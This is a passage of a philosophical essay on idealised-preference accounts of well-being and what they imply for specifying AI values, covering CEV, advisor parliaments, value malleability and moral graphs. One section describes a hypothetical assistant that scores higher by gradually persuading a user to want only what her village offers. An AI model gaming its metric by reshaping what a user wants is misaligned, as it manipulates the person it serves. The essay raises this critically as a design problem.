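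The man who would love pineapple but has never tasted it is in a similar position, because he is indifferent to it only through not knowing what it is like. In another of Sobel's examples, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, but they are incompatible and the marriage would be miserable. She wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. Sobel holds that a desire is more genuinely *for* its object when an accurate understanding of the object produces or sustains it. If something is good for a person because he wants it, it is reasonable to check that it really is the thing he wants.

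Enoch had also argued that subjectivists should start from actual desires, because only these connect a person's good to who he actually is. Sobel replies that nobody feels alienated from butter pecan ice cream just because he has not yet discovered that he likes it. Similarly, it would be strange for a traveller to refuse to ask locals about restaurants because the resulting desires might be alien to him. Counting every actual desire would not avoid alienation either, since it would include desires that a person wishes he did not have.

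Sobel did not persuade Enoch, who answered him in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Enoch again begins by observing that philosophers who base value on our responses rarely let all our actual responses count.

Sobel also points out that a theorist who wanted to rig the results would be unlikely to choose full information, since critics often complain that nobody can tell what a fully informed person would want. This defence does not work for self-worth, because we can predict fairly well how more of it would change Quoyle+'s advice, which is largely why adding it is tempting.

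### Toothpaste and liquorice

Sobel's argument supports any change that gives A+ a more accurate idea of what the options would be like. He accepts that an idealisation loses this support to the extent that it cannot do this. This is a real limitation, because he argued in 1994 that it is hard to see how anyone could accurately foresee all their possible lives. For example, someone who has had many first kisses can no longer experience another as a person who has never kissed anybody would.

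But the argument can justify changes other than giving A+ more information. When the tester has someone cleanse his palate, she changes the taster without telling him anything. Similarly, a trained ear may help A+ know what a life of music would be like, and empathy may help the tactless woman's advisor know what her friends go through. Such changes may also make A+ more autonomous, but on this argument they count as improvements only because they make the forecast more accurate.

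Self-worth is harder to classify. Perhaps Celie+ feels that Celie does not deserve good friends, and this feeling distorts how she imagines having them. The actual Celie might feel differently after a few years with Shug. If so, Celie+'s low self-worth is like the lingering taste of toothpaste, and the theorist should remove it.

But it might instead be like a dislike of liquorice. If the tester cured a man of that dislike before the test, she would not find out which flavour he likes best as he is. The dominated wife's belief in obedience seems more like the dislike, because she may accurately foresee a life elsewhere and still object to it. We would need to know whether Quoyle's self-loathing distorts his view of his options or is part of the outlook from which he judges them, and knowing what the options are like does not settle that.

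Sobel mentions another defence of idealisation, in the spirit of Hume. Desires cannot be true or false, but if someone forms them in light of complete and accurate information, reason has influenced them as far as it can. This defence also supports giving A+ the facts, but not making him more independent or self-assured.

Dale Dorsey's *Idealization and the Heart of Subjectivism* (2017) examines how idealisation fits with the reasons for being a subjectivist. If the main reason is that a person's good should reflect what she values, it seems legitimate to resolve contradictions among her values, or to extend them to things she has never considered, because the result would still be hers. These changes go beyond adding information, and they might help a man who despises himself but believes that everyone matters equally. They would not help the dominated wife if her values are already consistent.

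In another essay of the same year, *Why Should Welfare 'Fit'?*, Dorsey argued that we should not accept the internalist demand just because it is intuitive, since too many other intuitions conflict with it. Hawkins thinks Dorsey overstates this, because the supposed counterexamples rarely impress people who find internalism compelling. But Dorsey seems right to ask for a reason. A bare intuition that the wife's good must fit her does not settle whether it must fit her as she is or as she would be after five years at a different school.

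### A good life that a person cannot yet recognise

Hawkins suggests that subjectivists give up the acceptance test. They would still build their account entirely from the individual's psychology, without appealing to purely objective values, and they would still call a life good for someone only if it was good from within. But they would not require a bad life to seem bad from within. The dominated wife could therefore be badly off even though she approves of her life, and leaving could be best for her even though she cannot see this now.

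Hawkins later set out what must be true for something to be intrinsically good for a person. If the person is aware of it, she must respond positively to it at the time or have a continuing attachment to it. If she is unaware of it, it must be true that she would have responded positively had she known. The response can be a sensation, a feeling or a judgement of value. So someone could benefit from a friend's loyalty without knowing about it, provided she would have been glad to know.

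These conditions do not cover future goods. Hawkins gives the example of Martha, an artist with recurrent depression who suspects, correctly, that it improves her art. A drug would end the depressions and let her have healthy relationships, but it would change her personality slightly and make her much less creative. Suppose her life would go best if she took it. Martha might know all the facts about that life and not want to live it, because she cannot identify with the woman she would become. Hawkins accepts that taking the drug could still be her best choice.

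On this view, the theorist can consider how Martha or Celie would respond in each of the lives she might lead, so he does not have to make Martha+ or Celie+ wise enough to give good advice. This is a considerable advantage, but a person's responses can change in many ways, and the theorist must still decide which of those changes count. Quoyle, for example, might take a drug that made him enjoy being robbed, and he would then appreciate that life from within.

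Hawkins offers appreciation only as a necessary condition, so she does not have to call the drugged life good. But she would need a further reason to rank it below Quoyle's life in Newfoundland, and she would have to find that reason in his psychology to remain a subjectivist. Perhaps he would have more to enjoy in Newfoundland, or would care about it more deeply.

Hawkins mentions a view that Shelly Kagan has considered, on which objective goods improve a person's life only if she enjoys them. On that view too, a good life is good from within, but the person's attitudes are only part of what makes it good.

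Some subjectivists will object that a theory must defer to what a person now thinks of her own life. Hawkins finds it more natural to call a theory subjectivist if it relies only on the individual's psychology. The dispute is partly about the word "subjectivist", but dropping the acceptance requirement also has a practical disadvantage. The dominated wife can argue with an advisor who relies on her own standards. She has much less to say to one who tells her that she would agree if she lived differently, and a missionary who wanted her to enter a convent could tell her the same thing.

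### Counting only actual attitudes

A subjectivist could also do without A+, an option Eden Lin defends in *Why Subjectivists About Welfare Needn't Idealize* (2019). People want many foolish things, so the plausibility of this option depends a good deal on which actual attitudes count. As Hawkins explains, most theorists take a desire to be directed at something in the future, while Chris Heathwood uses the word for a favourable attitude to something at the time one has it.

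This makes a large difference to the standard cases. The man who has never eaten pineapple does not want any now, but he would like it while eating it, and that liking would make it good for him. The woman who wanted to marry her sweetheart does not want the marriage once she has it, so it does her no good. Neither case requires a fully informed advisor. We do have to imagine the person having the thing, but we would have to do that on any theory to work out what *would* be good for someone.

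Hawkins doubts that Heathwood's view still counts as a desire theory, since it is close to what Parfit called preference hedonism. Heathwood's view also gives some actual attitudes priority over others. So does Donald Hubin's, which, according to Sobel, gives authority only to actual intrinsic desires and treats a person's disappointment as a sign that she never had such a desire for what she got. Enoch replied that Hubin, like the idealisers, has to explain why only some desires count, and Heathwood has to explain this too. His restriction seems easier to justify than most, because a response to something one already has is less likely to be a response to something imaginary.

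Celie and Quoyle are fairly easy cases for a theory that corrects nobody's attitudes, though one might expect adaptive preferences to be disastrous for it. Celie hates being beaten, whatever she thinks she deserves, and Quoyle longs for love and does not get it. Celie+ might discount the beatings because she felt that Celie did not matter, but if only Celie's own responses to her life count, nobody has to judge whether Celie matters.

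The dominated wife has some attitudes that favour staying and others that favour leaving. Suppose we could score how much each one contributes to her well-being in a typical week. If she stays, her pride in her obedience might score 4, her hunger −3 and her loneliness −2, a total of −1. If she left, her shame might score −7 at first, regular meals 3 and new acquaintances 1, a total of −3. After a few years, the shame might shrink to −1 and her friendships grow to 5, which with 3 for meals gives a total of 7.

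Leaving would then be better for her in the long run, although she now rejects it. If the shame never faded and kept her from making friends, the total would remain at −3 and she would be better off staying. That seems reasonable. Her belief in obedience counts because it affects how she would feel in either life, but it does not by itself determine which life is better for her.

The hardest case is someone who has adapted completely. If the wife no longer minded hunger or loneliness, her life at home would score 4. A defender could say that she would be fairly well off but could be better off, because a fuller life would give her more to like. But a poor woman may enjoy a crust of bread as much as a rich one enjoys a banquet, and the theory would then rank their pleasures equally. This is very close to the mistake Sen warned against. The theory also cannot easily distinguish friendship from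 a drug that makes Quoyle cheerful about theft. So a theorist who stops idealising has to accept the results of whatever changes A has undergone, although he no longer has to decide which changes A+ should undergo.

### Objective and relational

Railton calls a person's good objective even though he ties it to the person's attitudes. This makes sense if value is *relational*, meaning that things are good for someone in particular. Penicillin is good medicine for most people but dangerous for those allergic to it. Whether it is safe depends on the patient, but not on what anyone believes. What a person is disposed to want is likewise a fact about him, and he can be wrong about it.

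As Zhuang explains, Railton thinks a realist account of value must meet two conditions. The facts must be independent of our opinions, and there must be feedback, meaning that we can interact with the facts and they can affect what we think and do. The facts about Lonnie's dehydration meet both conditions, since they held before he suspected them and eventually changed what he drinks when he feels ill abroad.

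This kind of realism differs from objectivism about well-being. If Lonnie were someone who would not care about feeling ill even with full information, relief from it would not be good for him on Railton's account. Still, the account is hard to classify by the grounding test, because Railton holds that the facts about Lonnie, not Lonnie+'s wish, make clear liquids good for him. It is perhaps best described as the view that hypothetical attitudes determine which facts are relevant, and those facts make the thing good.

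Railton could therefore tell Enoch that A+ does track something independent of her own wishes, namely facts about A. But this does not settle which changes to permit. One theorist could define a person's good using a Celie+ who has only the facts, and another could use a Celie+ with more self-worth. Both would describe objective relations, just as "poisonous to adults" and "poisonous to infants" are both objective. Celie could learn that staying is good for her in one sense and leaving is good for her in the other, and still want to know which sense she should care about.

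Railton's naturalism also restricts which changes he can choose. Hawkins points out that anyone who wants a naturalistic definition of well-being must describe the ideal conditions without evaluative terms. Railton therefore cannot give A+ "reasonable" self-esteem unless he can say in purely psychological terms how much that is.

### Circularity or no normative force

Zhuang uses the case of David and the music festival to argue that Railton's account cannot do everything he wants it to. If observers cannot know what David's idealised self, David+, would want, the account may be circular. If they can know, they must rely either on David's present desires, which would make value depend on David's mind, or on his idealised desires, which would give the actual David no reason to attend.

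The charge of circularity seems to rest on a confusion between what defines David's good and how observers could find out about it. Zhuang anticipates a reply of this kind, and answers that David's good would still depend on what David *thinks* is good for him. But Railton defines it by what David+ *wants* for David, and people can want things without thinking about their own good.

Zhuang's worry about independence also seems mistaken. Railton needs value to be independent of people's opinions, not of their psychology. If David loves music, that is a fact about his psychology that he could be wrong about.

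The loss of normative force is a more serious problem, since David may feel nothing for music now. Much depends on why David+ wants him to go. If music would overwhelm David the first time he heard it, as it does some people, his present indifference matters no more than the other man's indifference to pineapple. But if David would be bored all evening, and David+ wants him to go only because his idealisation included years of musical training, then Zhuang is right that David has no reason to go. A sensible David+, however, would know that David would be bored and would not want him to go.

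Zhuang thinks the same problem affects Lonnie. We feel sure that Lonnie+ would want him to get well, but Zhuang thinks this is only because we share Lonnie's interest in health. He doubts that people share enough interests to settle every case, since music may do nothing for David even if most people love it. He also denies that happiness is the only thing good in itself, because we usually think that liberty, justice and friendship are too. He is right that Lonnie is an easy case. But what most people want can be good evidence of what Lonnie+ would want without being part of the definition, just as other patients' reactions to penicillin are evidence about the next patient.

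Zhuang thinks the current version of the analysis cannot explain the link between the empirical and the normative, but he allows that independent natural facts about a person might provide the normative force. This is close to what Railton says about the reduction basis. Railton did not think anyone could prove the link. He relied partly on the psychological claim that people would be less confident in a desire if they became convinced that their informed selves did not support it. This claim is plausible when the informed self differs from the actual person mainly in what she knows. But the dominated wife might learn that she would want to leave if she had spent five years at a school she disapproves of, and be no less confident that she should stay.

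## What does the problem mean for AI values defined by idealised preferences?

A theorist who cannot decide how Quoyle+ should differ from Quoyle has an unfinished definition of well-being. An engineer who wants a machine to do what people would want if they were wiser also has to decide what counts as wiser, and the machine will act on that decision.

*Value specification* is the task of stating what an AI system should aim at, precisely enough for the system to use the statement. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* compares vague instructions to telling a chess program to make "good moves". The programmer needs a test that a computer can apply, such as whether a move leads to a winning position. No computer can search every possible game, but the test at least tells the programmer what to approximate.

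A list of values written by a designer would contain the designer's own mistakes. Arbital's online reference article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of ancient Greeks who tell a powerful AI system to bring about glorious deaths in battle.

The designer could instead have the system learn what people want from what they choose. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common model for this, called Boltzmann rationality:

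P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

A person is more likely to make choice c when its expected utility, E[U(c)], is higher. The number β measures how consistently the person picks the better option. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the probability of picking the best option approaches one.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, though the diamond is in box B. Suppose Fred would ask for A nine times out of ten. With β set at 1, the model implies that A is worth about 2.2 units more to him than B (the natural logarithm of 9). The model allows for random slips, but it treats a consistent mistake as a preference unless the designer also models Fred's beliefs. The designer can then separate Fred's wish for the diamond from his false belief about the boxes, and replace that belief with a true one.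 The system then aims at what Fred would want if he knew more, which is a first step towards idealising his preferences.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed in 2004 that a superintelligent system should begin from humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV). CEV is roughly what people would agree in wanting if they changed in four ways that he named.

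The first change is that we "knew more". For example, Fred learns where the diamond is and asks for box B. This change adds facts, which Railton also allows.

The second change is that we "thought faster". For example, someone might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks but, after another week's thought, prefer a simple method using three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky also uses the phrase for thinking smarter, even with additional neurons. Railton's A+ already has unlimited cognitive powers, so this adds little to Railton's list.

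Yudkowsky goes beyond Railton with the third change, that we "were more the people we wished we were". In his example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people. A system that can inspect Fred's mind finds that he simply hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. The system predicts that his wish to be free of hatred will grow stronger even after he stops believing in celestial beings, and that with less hatred he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the murder.

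This permits changes of character that the person already wants, much as the endorsement rule does. It gives a good result for Fred because his ideal is kind. But the dominated wife may wish she were more obedient, and extrapolating that wish would make her idealised self a worse advisor about her hunger.

The fourth is that we "had grown up farther together". Yudkowsky includes the effects of other people because he does not want to know what a person would become alone in a padded cell. A friendship like Celie's with Shug could then count. But people also make each other cruel, and he wants the process to capture the social forces that contribute to "niceness", not to search out, for example, the most appealing trash-talk television. He suggests that the extrapolated people might judge which influences to leave out. Their judgement would depend on the influences that had already shaped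 them, which is the circularity Carlsmith found in choosing a procedure by idealised attitudes.

Yudkowsky saw that people might not recognise themselves in their idealised selves. He used the term *distance* for how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person's present self. At a short distance, the person would readily agree after an explanation. At a medium distance, agreement would take long education and argument, and at a long distance the present self could not understand the volition at all. He proposed that distance should weaken instructions to do something much more than warnings against it. If our remote future selves would probably value cheesecake for reasons we could not grasp, this might justify protecting the world's cheesecakes but not filling our lives with them.

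This sensible precaution gives distant selves some authority without letting them take over, but it depends on what counts as doing nothing. A warning that the dominated wife must not go hungry sounds modest, and an instruction to get her away from her husband sounds drastic, but following the instruction may be the only way to heed the warning. In a passage added two days later, Yudkowsky moved the rule out of the core of his proposal because it might make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace.

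Yudkowsky meant coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as an *initial dynamic*, a starting process for finding out what process people's extrapolated selves would prefer, which would then replace it. The programmers would not need to get everything right, but their first definition of volition would have to be satisfactory. He acknowledged that different first definitions might lead to different final ones, each endorsed by its own standards, or might all lead to much the same one. If the final definitions differ, the result depends on which changes to people the programmers included in the first definition.

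When extrapolated wishes diverge, Yudkowsky would have the system leave options open. This works well for Ana, whose idealised selves disagree about which of two decent lives is better. But if Celie's idealised selves disagreed because some had spent more years with Mr. —, the same caution would leave her with him.

The later article on Arbital names three core directions of extrapolation: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and greater self-knowledge with some more self-control. Growing up together is not among them. The article concedes that self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others, and that even a term like "know more" seems value-laden. It recommends CEV only for a project that is extremely confident it can align an AI with complicated aims, and advises against trying it on a first system.

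The article's argument for CEV is that people can agree on a method when they disagree about answers. Two scientists with different estimates of the electron's mass would each object to programming the other's estimate into a machine, but both might accept programming in the rules of scientific inference. The argument is weaker for values, because the scientists already agree on how to correct a mistaken measurement, while a devout parent and a secular teacher may disagree about whether five years of critical schooling corrects a girl's values or damages them.

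### A theory of value or a way of finding out

In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson ask whether objections to ideal-advisor theories also threaten Yudkowsky's proposal. They quote Railton's definition of a person's good as an example of such a theory. They argue that working out what humanity would want may require working out, at least in part, what each individual would want. They call an individual's extrapolated volition *Personal CEV*, which closely resembles Railton's A+.

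Muehlhauser and Williamson take four objections from Sobel. The first is that a person has different idealised selves depending on when the idealisation starts, and these may disagree. The others are the familiar worries about amnesia, insanity, and an idealised self who thinks the actual person better off dead. They think all four could also apply to AI values defined by idealised preferences, depending on how the system extrapolates those preferences.

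But they also see a difference in purpose. Railton defines a person's good, while Personal CEV is a way for a machine to find out, with reasonable accuracy, what is of value to someone, so that the machine's successor creates a world that is good to live in.

For this more modest purpose, Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest a parliament, an idea they adapt from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The system simulates several versions of a person, starting from different times of life and developing along different paths. Some of these versions become members of the parliament, where they vote on what is best for the person and trade votes with each other. Muehlhauser and Williamson think this avoids the first three objections, because the disagreeing selves can reach a decision and no member has to live several lives. They concede that it may not avoid the last.

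Trading votes lets a member put more weight on what matters most to it. Suppose Ana's three selves vote on whether she should leave her village and whether she should marry young. The city self, who cares far more about leaving, could give another self its vote on marriage in return for a vote for leaving. Leaving would then win by two votes to one, though two of the three selves would rather she stayed. If the selves were not also voting on marriage, staying would win.

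This distinction justifies some imprecision, but it does much less to justify the choice of changes. We can say how often a medical test is wrong because we have other ways to find out who is ill. Similarly, if one parliament advises the dominated wife to stay and another, whose members went to a different school, advises her to leave, we need some other way to tell which is more accurate. A designer who calls the second parliament better because the wife would no longer go hungry if she left is relying on a view about her good that came from neither parliament.

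Muehlhauser and Williamson recognise part of this difficulty, noting that if most of a person's possible lives would drive her insane, choosing members of the parliament at random could produce "a vote by the mad". The dominated wife faces a more ordinary version of the problem. Most of the lives she might plausibly lead are in her own community, so a random parliament would consist largely of obedient wives. A commenter adds that members might not aim at the person's good, since each might argue for whatever would make her most like itself. Shemmer similarly complained that Railton gives A+ no standard for advising A.

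### When the system causes the changes

Railton's A+ is imaginary, so Lonnie+ cannot make Lonnie like clear liquids. But an AI system that talks to people every day can change what they like while trying to serve them.

Suppose a company scores an assistant by how many of Ana's wishes come true. If the assistant helps her pursue the life she hopes for in the city, six of her ten wishes will come true. If it gradually persuades her to want only what the village offers, nine of ten will. The assistant therefore scores higher by changing what Ana wants. The company could count only the wishes she had at the start, but then the assistant would get no credit for helping her discover an interest in chemistry. If the company instead counted the wishes she would have after suitable improvement, it would have to say which improvements are suitable.

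Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that some influence of this kind is unavoidable. They draw on extensive psychological research to divide preferences into passing wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. All of these can change, and people often form a preference while answering a question about it. People like a medical treatment more when a doctor describes its results by how many patients survive rather than how many die, even if the numbers are equivalent. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak.

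So a system that asks Ana whether she would rather stay or leave may help to create the preference it records. This adds to Velleman's worry that the way a person represents a fact can affect what she wants. A philosopher can stipulate that Ana+ considers her options in every form at once, but an assistant has to describe them in a particular wording and order.

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems increasingly affect which changes occur. Designers must therefore avoid both causing value change illegitimately and preventing legitimate change. Ammann rejects the conclusion that AI systems should avoid influencing values at all.

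The second mistake is easy to overlook. In one of Ammann's examples, George asks an AI assistant which hobby to take up. If the assistant optimises for the values George already has, he is less likely to discover something he would have come to love. His values stay narrower than they might have been, even though nobody has manipulated him. An assistant that always tailored its advice to the dominated wife's belief in obedience could harm her in the same way.

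Ammann judges the legitimacy of a change roughly by how far people determine it themselves. This test counts against secret manipulation and in favour of deliberately learning to love music. It is less helpful for unplanned changes. Celie did not decide to acquire more self-respect from Shug, whereas the dominated wife may deliberately work at becoming more submissive. To call Celie's change the more self-determined one, we would need to explain what self-determination requires, which raises the same disagreements as explaining autonomy.

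### Negotiated standards

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would stop treating preferences as the target of alignment. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and sometimes cannot compare those values on one scale. They also argue that it is unclear what serving someone's preferences means once these change or conflict. A system could represent Ana's two lives as incomparable instead of forcing them into a ranking, but this would not settle how it should treat her.

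They propose that each AI system should follow normative standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a relevant stake should negotiate these standards. A general assistant, for example, should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. We regulate doctors in a similar way. A doctor must tell patients the truth and ask for their consent, and she can do both without a complete theory of what is good for them.

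The proposal requires a choice about how a system may influence people. It has no A+, so it requires no choice about how A+ should differ from A. A standard might require an assistant to answer the dominated wife's questions honestly, tell her where she could get food, and refuse to report her questions to her husband, and it could do so without settling whether she ought to leave.

That is a real advantage, especially when nobody can agree on the idealisation. But her husband has a stake in the standard too, and she might support a rule that assistants should uphold a husband's authority. The negotiators could exclude such a rule by appealing to her interests, or they could require fair bargaining conditions. Either way, they would need an account of when her agreement is good evidence that a rule serves her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a critical review and research agenda,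 and do not claim to have settled such questions.

### Asking people which values are wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) let real people judge changes in values. They define a value as a set of things a person attends to when choosing, where the person sees attending to them as part of living well and not merely as a means to something else. One value is wiser than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second. The wiser value might clarify what really mattered about the other, or balance it with something else that matters.

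They tested the idea, with funding from OpenAI, on 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. It worked as follows:

1. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might put to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do.
2. A chatbot running on GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what the reply should take into account, and turned the answer into a short description of a value.
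3. GPT-4 wrote stories in which a fictional person moved from one participant's value to another's.
4. Participants read three such stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser.
5. If a majority agreed, the researchers recorded a link from the first value to the second.

The resulting network, called a *moral graph*, had 85 values and 100 links. The judgements about which values were wiser formed only one small cycle. About 89 percent of participants thought their own value's position was fair, including people whose value others had judged less wise.

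The researchers looked for the wisest values using PageRank, a method for ranking web pages. A value ranks higher if people judge it wiser than another value that also did well. Women who had had or considered an abortion most often expressed a value called "Informed Autonomy". It rose towards the top of this ranking as the researchers counted more people's judgements, but slipped slightly if they counted only direct votes. They take this as a sign that the method identifies expertise without anyone choosing the experts. Mill also gave authority to people with the relevant experience, but he selected his judges in advance. The evidence is only suggestive because it comes from one value and one question.

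This approach permits the changes that most participants regard as gains in wisdom. It is easier to inspect than CEV, which Klingefjord and colleagues criticise for treating people as black boxes whose wishes a machine must guess. It might also offer the dominated wife a change she could recognise as an improvement. If her obedience is really a way of caring for her family, she might accept that it is wiser to care for the whole household, herself included.

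But someone could write an equally moving story about a tired young woman who stops thinking of her own comfort and finds peace in her duty. Most people in the wife's village might well say that this woman had become wiser. GPT-4 wrote the study's stories to make each change look like a plausible gain, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to determine how far a convincing story can sway people. Showing different participants equally persuasive stories in which the change runs the other way would be a good test. Participants thought the result was fair, which is useful evidence that they would accept it, but people can accept a procedure that gives bad advice.

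Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a superintelligent system could add new values to the graph, with people checking each step. But someone might accept each of ten small steps and still be appalled by the last value when she compares it with her first. The ranking method assumes that judgements of wisdom carry over from step to step, but the researchers found support for this over only one step.

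When they published the study, they had not yet trained a model on a moral graph. A later funding proposal on Manifund, where donors support research projects, outlined a plan to produce a trained model and a dataset in four to six months. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, include the moral graph in a wider programme of "thick models of value", which they describe as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

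Edelman and colleagues make a familiar objection to idealised preferences. They argue that the notion of a preference cannot settle what counts as "full information", so theorists bring in outside judgements about flourishing and authenticity. Their own models restrict what can count as a value, excluding such things as addictions and passing fads, but leave people free to hold different values. They compare this to a grammar, which limits how people may form sentences without telling them what to say. The restriction seems reasonable for addictions, but the dominated wife's obedience would probably count as a value, since it guides her choices and she thinks it is part of living well.

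### Changes that people endorse

Other writers would let the person affected choose the changes. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. Some of them work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but the paper is a research proposal, not a statement of company policy. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which a user authorises a system to help her act in line with her higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition". Users could choose a system that supports their long-term growth or one that simply follows instructions.

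This would work well for the tactless woman if she wants to become a better friend. She could ask an assistant to point out when a remark might hurt someone, and if her sympathy grew as a result, the change would serve an aim she already had. Quoyle could ask for help with his self-esteem if he wished he had more. In both cases the actual person authorises the change, so we don't need to explain why they should listen to an imaginary advisor.

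But the dominated wife could authorise an assistant to make her more submissive, and this proposal seems to give the assistant no reason to refuse. She might also never ask for help that would let her see her life differently. The proposal protects her from other people's ideas about her good, but it does so by relying on the ideas she has now.

Kanwal and Tran ask for more than consent at the start. They want the whole course of a person's changing values to be coherent, "reflectively endorsed", well grounded in evidence and protected from manipulation, and they want it to leave the person more capable under uncertainty. These conditions allow many changes the person did not request, but they would rule out an assistant that kept the wife ignorant of other lives.

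The conditions can conflict, however. The wife might endorse her obedience on reflection, as part of a perfectly coherent outlook, while becoming less and less capable of living any other way. A designer would then have to decide whether her endorsement or her capability matters more. An assistant that gradually changed her values could also produce her endorsement by changing what she approves of. Her answer may then depend on whether she is asked before the change, when she would judge by her present outlook, or afterwards, when she would judge by one the assistant helped to create.
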